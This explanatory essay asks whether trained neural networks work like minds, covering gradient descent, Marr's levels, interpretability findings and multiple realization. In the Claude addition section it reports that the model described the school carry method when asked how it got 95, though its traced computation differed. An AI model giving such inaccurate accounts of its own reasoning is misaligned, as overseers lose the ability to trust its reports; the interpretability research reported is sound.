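# Do trained AI systems work like minds, and can they be used to study the brain?

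## How a trained network comes about, and the argument that it differs from a mind

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. Such networks recognise images, translate between languages, play board games and generate the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Programmers write the code that runs the units, but the rules by which a finished network sorts photographs or continues a sentence come from training. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections until the output is good enough.

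A brain also consists of many cells joined by connections of varying strength, which change with experience. Some neuroscientists therefore use artificial networks as models of the brain. Others object that the resemblance is slight, and that a system shaped by trial and correction on a computer may work in a way that has little to do with human thought. Much of the disagreement is about what training does and what it leaves undetermined.

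A *trained network* is an artificial neural network that got its internal numbers from repeated trial and correction rather than from a programmer. People in the field sometimes call such a system "grown". A *designed system*, such as a pocket calculator or a payroll program, is one for which someone specified the parts and their roles before building it.

### Units, weights and layers

Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* (a stored number that sets how strongly that connection counts) and adds up the results. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, a primer for biologists, explain this sum as a comparison between the inputs and the weights. For inputs of a given overall strength, the sum is largest when the pattern of inputs matches the pattern of weights. The unit then adds another adjustable number, the bias, and passes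 the total through a fixed curve. A common curve leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer. One or more *hidden layers* sit between them, each working on the results of the layer before. Without the curve, hidden layers wouldn't let the network compute anything more, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With it, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Networks with more than one hidden layer are called "deep", and depth saves units because later layers can reuse what earlier ones have computed.

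This mathematical result guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no practical way to find them. A large language model has billions of weights, far too many to choose by hand.

### Try, score and adjust

Training starts with random weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, which a formula scores, usually by its distance from a desired output. Every weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats with the next example.

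The hard part is finding the direction in which to change the weights, which *gradient descent* calculates. The alternatives are to change the weights at random and keep whatever helps, or to nudge each weight in turn and run the whole network again to see the effect. Kriegeskorte and Golan discuss both and find them too slow in practice for networks with millions of weights.

The simplest case has one connection and no curve. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the desired output, or target, is 3. The network's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The *gradient* is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, which here is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. The procedure multiplies the gradient by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight, which gives 0.5 −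 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3. The output is now 2.6 and the error is (2.6 − 3)² = 0.16. A second step brings the weight to 1.46 and the error below 0.01, and further steps approach 1.5, the weight that gives exactly 3. The step size has to be small because a large one can overshoot. With a step size of 0.3, the first adjustment would take the weight to 2.9 and raise the error to 7.84.

In a real network, a weight deep inside affects the output through many later units. *Backpropagation* works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find the gradient for every weight in one sweep. Each weight's gradient is the product of how active the sending unit was and how much the receiving unit's total affected the error. If the sending unit was inactive, the weight had no effect on the error for this example, so the example leaves it unchanged. In practice, engineers average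 the gradients over a small batch of examples before each step, which gives a steadier direction without going through the whole data set.

The score depends only on the output, so a method no engineer would have thought of scores the same as a conventional one if both give the right answer. Kriegeskorte and Golan note that many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so a low error does not determine how the network is arranged inside.

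### Predicting the next word, and learning from reward

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the lower the probability it gave to the token that came next, the larger the error. Any existing text can therefore serve as training material, and people don't need to label it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events the words describe, as well as about which words tend to go together.

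*Reinforcement learning* trains a system without giving it the correct answers. The system tries actions and receives a reward that measures how well they turned out. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a board game, the reward may come only at the end, as a win or a loss, and it doesn't identify which move should have been different. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of links between neuroscience and computing, traces reinforcement learning to research on animal learning and conditioning.

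Chatbot developers commonly use both methods, first prediction and then reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some of the past year's significant gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science, came from techniques that let systems generate intermediate steps before a final answer. When developers reward only a correct final answer, they don't specify what those steps should be, just as they don't specify the weights.

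### Representations and levels of analysis

Researchers look for *representations* inside both networks and brains. A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses. If a set of hidden units responds differently to dogs and to cats, it carries information about the animal, but it represents the animal in this sense only if the rest of the network uses that difference.

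The same information can take more than one form, and the form affects what a system can easily do with it. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on vision, illustrated this with numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The Arabic form makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and the binary form whether it is a power of two, while the Roman form makes multiplication hard.

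Marr also proposed that a system which processes information needs explaining at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example. The *computational* level describes what problem the machine solves and why. The register adds prices because addition fits what we expect of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the bill, and returning an item cancels its price. The *algorithmic* level describes the representation and procedure it uses, perhaps decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The *implementation* level describes the physical parts, here wires and transistors. A child who adds from right to left on paper may follow the same procedure with very different parts. Another register might add in binary, solving the same problem with a different procedure. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice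 at each.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, which people understand because they wrote it down explicitly, and show that it predicts some odd behaviour. When experimenters asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. How common a number is should not affect a system built for counting. The example also calls for caution at the computational level, because the problem the developers set, predicting text, differs from the one the user sets, counting letters.

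Trained networks differ from cash registers at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues write that a language model's procedures and representations are "not pre-defined"; the model acquires them in training. The engineer who built the register could explain it at all three levels. A language model's developers know its objective and can read every weight, but they have to discover the algorithmic level in between.

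### Descent from a model of nerve cells

The units come from a theory of the nervous system. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated the neuron as an all-or-none device that fires when enough of its inputs are active and no inhibiting input is. A neuron's firing could then represent a true proposition, and a net of neurons a logical formula. They gave a method for designing nets with a specified behavior, and worked out a net that would produce a known illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment. These nets were designed, and the theory assumed that their structure does not change with time. To account for learning, McCulloch and Pitts substituted an equivalent, fictitious net with fixed connections, but they were careful not to present this as an explanation of how learning happens.

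In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a mechanism for learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are repeatedly active together. Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 network could learn, but only by adjusting the weights in its last stage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) traces the work from there to 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers to do tasks that are impossible without them. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and from then on engineers largely worked independently of the field and kept whatever lowered the error. The historian Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, calls the 1943 framework "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous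 systems.

AI research was never fully separate from neuroscience. The design of many image-recognition networks goes back to experiments on the visual cortex of cats. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) traces both deep learning and reinforcement learning to ideas from neuroscience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, goes further and traces all the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. However, this history is weak evidence about how networks work now, and the argument against treating them as models of the mind does not depend on denying it.

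### The argument in five steps

Doubts about what trained networks can teach us about minds take several forms. Set out in order, they make an argument of five steps:

1. Training selects for behaviour and leaves the workings unspecified.
2. So trained networks work unlike designed systems.
3. Their training differs, in ways that matter, from what shaped the brain.
4. So their workings differ in kind from human cognition.
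5. So what researchers find inside them does not by itself tell us about the brain.

A *difference in kind* is one that more data, size or practice would not remove, because the two systems need different explanations.

Hardly anyone disputes that training leaves a network's inner workings unspecified. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing explanations of these models' workings as partial and limited to processes simpler than their high-level abilities. People disagree about how much the workings can vary. Developers still choose the objective, the training data, the learning rule and the architecture, meaning the layout of units and connections (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023, *The neuroconnectionist research programme*). If these choices are restrictive enough, they might leave only a few ways of doing the task.

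That affects the contested inference that trained networks are unlike designed systems. A procedure that nobody specified may still be the one an engineer would have chosen. Even if trained networks are unlike designed systems, that doesn't distinguish them from brains, because nobody designed the brain part by part either. Ku and colleagues find this parallel encouraging because computer scientists now have systems that they built but do not understand, and cognitive scientists have long experience with minds, which they do not understand either.

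The argument that a trained network differs from a mind has to rest on the claim that their training differs in ways that matter. Researchers agree that the two have different histories but dispute whether the differences matter. Networks can train on more images or words than a person could get through in a lifetime, and researchers do not agree on whether evolution should count as part of the brain's training. Doerig and colleagues treat objectives, data, learning rules and architectures as things to vary, so that researchers can study a gap between network and brain by experiment.

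People disagree most openly about whether trained networks differ in kind from minds. Yulia Sandamirskaya, who works on brain-inspired technology for assistive robots, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that networks trained by backpropagation do not learn, represent or reason the way we do. Yet language models make some of the same mistakes as people. The probability of A plus that of B should equal the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A or B". People's estimates break this rule systematically, and Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's did so in a similar pattern. Language models also share the human tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is agreeable. But similar mistakes need not come from similar procedures, especially in a system trained on human writing.

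The conclusion is modest, since "by itself" leaves open that findings about networks may apply to the brain once someone has checked them against brains. Doerig and colleagues want to do roughly this. They defend networks as a language for stating theories of the brain that experiments can refute. Their critics reply that networks differ too much from biology, often behave in non-human ways, and are too complex to yield real insight. Vision research has produced evidence for both sides. For some years, networks that were better at recognising images also came closer to primate perception and neural responses. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, find on three benchmarks that this likeness has stopped growing, and in some cases shrunk, as networks approach or pass human accuracy. They still support computational models,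 but want vision science to develop its own, starting from biological visual systems rather than from benchmarks built on internet-scale collections of images.

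## What training leaves inside a network that a designer would not have put there

People who build or study language models often say that AI is "grown". This combines the first two claims of the argument, that nobody specified how AI works and that it therefore works unlike a designed system.

### What people infer from "grown"

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind Claude, contrasts language models with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions of training, much as a gardener chooses the species, the watering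 and the trellis, but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that you can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how it works.

Amodei's conclusions are mostly about risk. Developers who can't see a model's mechanisms can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out, so he wants much more work on *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. He does not conclude that those mechanisms are unlike a brain's. His examples of things that people understand in principle but not in detail include economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain, so by that standard a brain is grown too. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who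 work on interpretability at Anthropic, draw a similar parallel in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with evolution, whose simple principles produce intricate results. They compare their task to a biologist's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, titled the second chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that gradient descent tends to keep whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, even if that mechanism brings in a drive that nobody intended. Another page of the supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it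 meant. They estimate that today's models are less than a thousandth as well understood, but say they did not calculate the figure.

The same page describes an odd mechanism that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found in a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the model answered 9.11. The researchers had already recorded which pieces of text most strongly activated each part of the network, and had trained another model to summarise those records in English. Some of the parts most active during the wrong answer usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer, which suggests that their activity had contributed to the error. No engineer would design a comparison of decimals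 to involve parts that respond to Bible verses.

Much of what these writers say is about how little anyone understands trained networks, which doesn't show how the networks are organised. Even a well-organised program looks opaque to someone who has just opened it. Researchers can find out whether trained networks are organised differently from designed systems only by looking inside the networks.

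### One function from many sets of weights

Different weights can make a network compute the same function. A simple example is a linear network with two weights, which has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The first weight multiplies the input to give the hidden unit's value, and the second multiplies that value to give the output, so any two pairs of weights with the same product compute the same function.

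With weights of 2 and 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 in the middle and 30 at the end. With weights of 6 and 1, the same input becomes 30 in the middle and stays 30. Both networks multiply every input by 6, so you can't distinguish them by their behaviour, even though their middle values differ. Any two weights whose product is 6 give the same outputs, including 0.5 and 12, or −2 and −3.

With the same data and goal, the random starting point determines which of these pairs gradient descent reaches. If the steps are small, each one changes the squares of the two weights by almost the same amount, so the difference between the squares stays nearly constant. If the weights start at 0 and 2.24, the first square minus the second is about −5, and training ends at 2 and 3, since 4 − 9 = −5. If they start at 5.92 and 0, the difference is about 35, and training ends at 6 and 1, since 36 − 1 = 35.

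Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove the point for larger networks of this kind. They study linear networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, because these can be analysed completely. For a network with two layers of weights, they work out every setting that reaches the lowest possible error. In one task, the network receives a random code for each item and has to output the item's place in a family tree. Items that are close in the tree produce similar activity in the hidden layer in some solutions, but in others with the same error, the structure of the hidden activity is unrelated to the tree. Neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noise in the input requires the hidden layer to follow the tree.

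Noise in the weights narrows the choice. Suppose noise adds 0.1 to one of the weights in the two-weight network. If the weights are 6 and 1, adding 0.1 to the second makes the network multiply by 6.6 instead of 6. If both weights are about 2.45, the network multiplies by about 6.24, whichever weight changes. Braun and colleagues show that the networks that best withstand such noise must have hidden activity that reflects the task. They offer this as a reason why artificial and biological networks so often have similar representations.

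Their smallest example also has a weight that training does not constrain. If one input is always zero during training, its weight never affects the error and can take any value. Two networks may then give the same outputs in every case so far, but different outputs as soon as that input is nonzero. Hidden differences can therefore affect later behaviour, even if no existing test detects them.

Multiplying by 2 then 3 is arguably hardly a different procedure from multiplying by 6 then 1, since one middle value is just three times the other. The example proves that a network's behaviour doesn't determine how it works inside, and philosophers call the general form of this idea multiple realization. But it doesn't show how much two real solutions can differ. Networks that learned something a person would recognise as a task are more helpful for that.

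### Addition by rotation

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reconstructed how a small network had learned to find the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers is divided by 113. People do the same kind of arithmetic on a clock, with 12 in place of 113. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 plus 5 is 14, which is 2 more than 12.

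A programmer would add the numbers and subtract the limit if the sum was too large, but the trained network turned the numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. No separate subtraction is needed, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

The network can't add angles directly, because it stores each one as a pair of numbers, a cosine and a sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. For 270° these are 0 and −1, and for 150° they are about −0.87 and 0.5. Rules from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

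- The cosine of the sum is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.
- The sine of the sum is the first sine times the second cosine, plus the first cosine times the second sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, so the answer is again 2.

The network gives each candidate answer a score that is highest when the candidate's angle matches the combined angle. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3, which are 30° away, score 0.87. This lead is small, and with 113 positions only about 3° apart it would be tiny. The network therefore uses several circles at once, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. On a second clock that advances 150° per hour, 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 a total of 2, and no other hour gets more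 than 1.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation, which means switching off part of a system to see how its behaviour changes. Removing the activity in the network's main circles ruined its answers, while removing the rest did not.

The procedure is surprising in a computer, which can already add, but it uses one method for every pair of numbers, and a mathematician would recognise it at once. Early in training, the network memorised the sums it had seen and failed on the others. It began to get unseen sums right only much later, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Training included *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all the weights and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. The memorised answers faded as the network came to rely on the circles.

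### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds in another way. Lindsey and colleagues studied how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They searched its internal activity for *features*, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and traced how one feature affects the next.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes several parallel paths. One estimates the sum, here at about 92, and another works out the last digit exactly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be rough, because any error smaller than 5 leads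 to the same answer.

At school, people learn to add the 6 and the 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In the paths that the researchers traced, the rough estimate, not a carried 1, makes the first digit a 9 instead of an 8. But when they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1, so its description is poor evidence of how it adds. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

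This one sum supports only limited conclusions. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in a substitute model, which imitates Claude with parts that are easier to read, and then tested the results by changing activity in Claude itself. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even for those it captures only a small fraction of the model's computation. They offer their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works. Claude may well have other paths to 95 that their tools missed.

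The same model also has mechanisms that look much more like something an engineer might have planned. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates features for Texas and then uses them to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the answer depended on the intermediate step. But a shortcut from Dallas to Austin ran alongside the two-step route. Anthropic also found that prompts in English, French and Chinese activate shared features for ideas such as smallness and oppositeness, which would not happen if the model were made of separate fragments for each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models may be more unified in this respect.

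### A circuit that exploited its chip

Systems produced by methods other than gradient descent can be even stranger. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to produce an electronic circuit on a chip whose logic cells and wiring a computer could rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at a different voltage for each.

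An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, a regular pulse for timing the signal, but Thompson provided none. His program began with random arrangements of a hundred cells, loaded each arrangement onto the real chip and scored its output. Arrangements that scored higher had more descendants, which carried random changes. After a few thousand generations, the circuit did the task.

Thompson found that he could hold many of the cells at a fixed value without any effect. Some others mattered even though no chain of wiring connected them to the output. They must have influenced the rest of the circuit through the physical properties of the chip, perhaps the power supply or electromagnetic effects. When he loaded the same arrangement onto a different part of the chip, it worked less well.

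Electronic engineers take care to keep such influences out, so that each cell behaves as a simple switch and they can think about one part at a time. Thompson's scoring did not require this, and evolution kept whatever raised the score. A language model can exploit accidents of its training data but not of the chip it runs on, because its arithmetic gives practically the same results on any hardware. Brains evolved in living tissue, so in this respect they are closer to Thompson's circuit than to a language model like Claude.

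### One skull, two histories

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw exactly the same picture but came about in different ways. None of the earlier cases makes this kind of comparison.

Each network draws one picture. It takes a point's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour for that point. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Researchers can draw each hidden unit's activity in the same way to see what the unit contributes.

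The pictures came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw fifteen images and picked one or more as parents. A program then combined and altered the networks that had drawn them to produce the next fifteen. The networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Nobody set a target, and visitors followed whatever looked interesting, often continuing from images that others had published. Separate lines of descent led to a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

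Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and curves but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked the same.

The two networks had little in common internally. The evolved network had left-right symmetry from an early layer onward, and different units handled the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's hidden units showed irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull matched only in the final picture.

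The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, some weights controlled recognizable features. One changed the height of the mouth, and another made an eye appear to wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained skull usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple, a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem.

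Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles parts that belong together, such as the two matching halves of a skull, separately. It is entangled because features that should be independent, such as an apple's size and its stem, affect one another. The researchers compare this organisation to badly written software, full of copied code and special cases.

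They also checked whether the disorder came from the way they had looked for it. Networks using ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative totals into zero, were disordered too. Looking at single units could miss order if each meaningful quantity were spread over many of them, so they regrouped the units' activity by a standard statistical method. The result was slightly more orderly, but far less so than the evolved network. Varying random combinations of weights, instead of single weights, gave the same contrast as before.

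The difference is striking, but the test covers only three pictures, all from a collection of notable finds, and the researchers judged order largely by looking at images. They chose which sweeps of the weights to print, trying to present both methods at their best, and published all the sweeps online. The people who used Picbreeder may also have supplied much of the order, since people tend to like symmetry. Each trained network learned from just one picture. The one trained on a skull never saw another, so it gained nothing from treating the two halves as connected. Kumar and colleagues wonder whether a network trained on many skulls would learn the symmetry, and leave that experiment to others.

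Their case that language models have the same problem is weaker. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave the right total for a list of pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese each time. It seems to have learned to count objects and animals separately. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but it may have learned either one general way of counting or just more separate ones. They also cite better evidence from a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activity carried information about the state of the board, but it updated that information with a large collection of narrow rules. One rule applied only if a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

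The skulls show that two systems can behave identically and still be organised very differently. Both networks were grown rather than designed, including the one that an engineer would find easier to understand and modify.

### What makes a grown system orderly

Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to aim directly at pictures that visitors had already discovered. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which may be a sign of the same disorder. This makes the fixed target a likely cause, and Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent as such. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process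 favored finding the symmetry first.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved circuits made of simple logic gates. The circuits received two pairs of inputs, and one goal was to give a signal when the inputs differed from each other in both pairs. When that goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits worked, but their parts were hard to separate. Kashtan and Alon then switched back and forth between this goal and giving a signal when the inputs differed in either pair. The circuits that evolved this way had a distinct part for comparing each pair and another that combined the results. When the goal changed again, a few alterations to the combining part were enough. Small neural networks evolved in the same way also became modular.

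A modular circuit adapted more easily than a tangled one when the goal changed, because both goals used the same two comparisons, but it was no better at either goal alone. Similarly, designers usually divide a program into modules because they expect to have to change it later.

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a general account of when this kind of order arises in trained networks. Freeborn, a philosopher of science, regards fragmentation as the default because there are many ways to fit the data, training usually finds a patchwork before a single structure, and there is little pressure to simplify once predictions are good enough. Unification typically also requires training that strongly favours simpler solutions and a subject with a regularity for the network to discover. Addition that wraps around at a fixed limit met both conditions in Nanda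 and colleagues' experiment, because such sums have the regularity of a circle and weight decay favoured simpler solutions. Kumar and colleagues caution that this late unification depends on the amount of data and the exact strength of the weight decay, so it may not happen often elsewhere.

Language models are trained under some conditions that favour order and others that work against it. Their training text contains countless tasks with parts in common, rather like Kashtan and Alon's related goals, and this may be why Claude uses the same features for different languages. But the training also presents calculus and simple arithmetic at the same time, whereas a child learns to count years before hearing of calculus. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this makes a model more likely to develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse, but they have not tested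 the idea in a language model.

The fact that a system was trained is therefore a reason to suspect that it is organized differently from a designed one, but it doesn't show that it is. Someone who trains a system can't count on its parts having known roles, as an engineer who assembled it from such parts could. But training doesn't always produce a patchwork, and the evidence so far links the outcome to specific conditions: the starting weights, noise, a preference for small weights, changing goals and the order of learning. Two trained or evolved systems can differ from each other more than one of them differs from a carefully engineered system. So the fact that nobody designed Claude or the brain is no reason to think that they work alike or that they work differently. Either conclusion would need evidence about the conditions under which each of them developed.

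## What it means for two minds to differ in kind

The claim that a trained network differs in kind from a human mind could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. Three correspond to Marr's levels of analysis, and the fourth is about what would happen if one of the systems grew or learned more.

| Claim | Marr's level | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The systems consist of different materials | Implementation | An examination of the parts |
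| They follow different procedures for the same problem | Algorithmic | Different mistakes or delays, or different effects when someone alters an intermediate step |
| They solve different problems | Computational | Cases where a good answer to one problem is a bad answer to the other |
| No added data or size would close the gap | None | A difference that persists as one system gains experience or size |

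Computer chips and nerve cells are different materials, and AI systems also follow different procedures from brains. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that a transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, tracks word order by attaching a position label to each word, whereas a brain holds the recent past in its continuing activity. Neither difference shows whether AI systems and brains solve different problems, or whether more training would make them more alike.

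### Four comparisons

A bird and an aeroplane are made of different materials and fly in different ways. A bird flaps its wings to stay up and move forward, while an aeroplane uses fixed wings for lift and engines for thrust. The same aerodynamics explains why both stay in the air. It doesn't explain how a bird lands on a branch or finds food, and making an aeroplane bigger wouldn't help it do either.

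Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately and from different kinds of cells but have almost the same structure, so different histories don't always lead to different designs. The eyes still differ in some details. For example, octopus eyes lack the blind spot that human eyes have where the optic nerve leaves the retina.

A schoolchild who adds 36 and 59 and gets 85 instead of 95 has probably forgotten to carry the 1. A pocket calculator that adds in binary would make different mistakes. For example, it would show 91 if the binary digit worth 4 were stuck at zero. We can tell from these mistakes that the child and the calculator use different procedures to solve the same problem. With practice, the child gets faster and more accurate but still doesn't add in binary.

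Suppose a chess novice works out the consequences of each move one at a time, while a master recognises the position and sees a good move at once. They also follow different procedures for the same problem, but the master was once a novice, and practice produced the difference. So experience can remove some differences in procedure but may not remove others.

### The same state in different materials

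Since the 1960s, philosophers have debated whether one mental state can occur in physically different systems, an idea called multiple realization. Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), used this idea to argue against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If that theory were true, every animal in pain would be in that state, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. The theory makes the same claim about every other mental state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought an exception overwhelmingly probable. Hunger, for instance, occurs in both mammals and octopuses but probably corresponds to a different physical state in each.

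Putnam proposed that mental states are *functional* states, defined by their causes and effects. Thirst, for example, makes an animal look for something to drink and goes away once it has drunk enough. A list of such causes and effects could describe an octopus, a person or a machine without mentioning what it is made of.

Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. He argued that even if everything psychologists study is physical, it doesn't follow that psychology reduces to physics. *Linguistics as a “special science”* (Elffers, 2019) quotes his example of money. People can pay with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque, and physics has no single category for all of these. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this is still the mainstream view in the philosophy of mind.

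If Putnam and Fodor are right, running on a chip doesn't by itself make a network different in kind from a mind. But their argument gives little support for using networks to study brains. Putnam treats similar behaviour as a reason to expect similar functional organisation, and as a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details. The two networks that drew the same skull suggest that even inferring similar functional organisation is risky.

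### Whether closer description removes the sameness

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, reply that the octopus example depends on an uneven comparison. Philosophers describe hunger so broadly that it covers both species, and then describe the brains in enough detail to tell them apart. Hunger also differs between the species when it is described in as much detail as the brains, because octopuses and people look for different foods in different ways. The brains are alike if they are described as broadly as hunger was. Bechtel and Mundale add that it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying in what respect.

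They also point out that neuroscientists routinely compare species. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the human brain in 1909, drew on 55 species and gave matching areas the same numbers. Researchers have since learned much of what they know about human vision by studying macaque monkeys, an approach that would make little sense if each species saw in its own way. But the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, in a discussion of *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, objects that a function can have the same location in two brains and still work differently in each.

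In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro use corkscrews to try to explain which differences make two things distinct realizations of the same kind. A waiter's corkscrew has one lever and another common type has two. Both pull corks, but by different mechanisms, so they are different realizations of a corkscrew. Two waiter's corkscrews that differ only in colour are the same realization, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A slightly longer handle does affect the pull, but handles vary that much within a single type, so it doesn't make a different realization either.

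Many well-known examples fail this standard. In one experiment, researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. According to Janet Levin's review of the book, Polger and Shapiro answer that these ferrets saw less well than normal ones, and that they saw better the more closely the rewired area had come to resemble normal visual cortex. Memory occurs in sea slugs, mice and people, but Polger and Shapiro divide it into several abilities, each found in only some of these animals. According to Godman, in *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, they do accept one natural example, the eye, which takes one form in insects and another in mammals.

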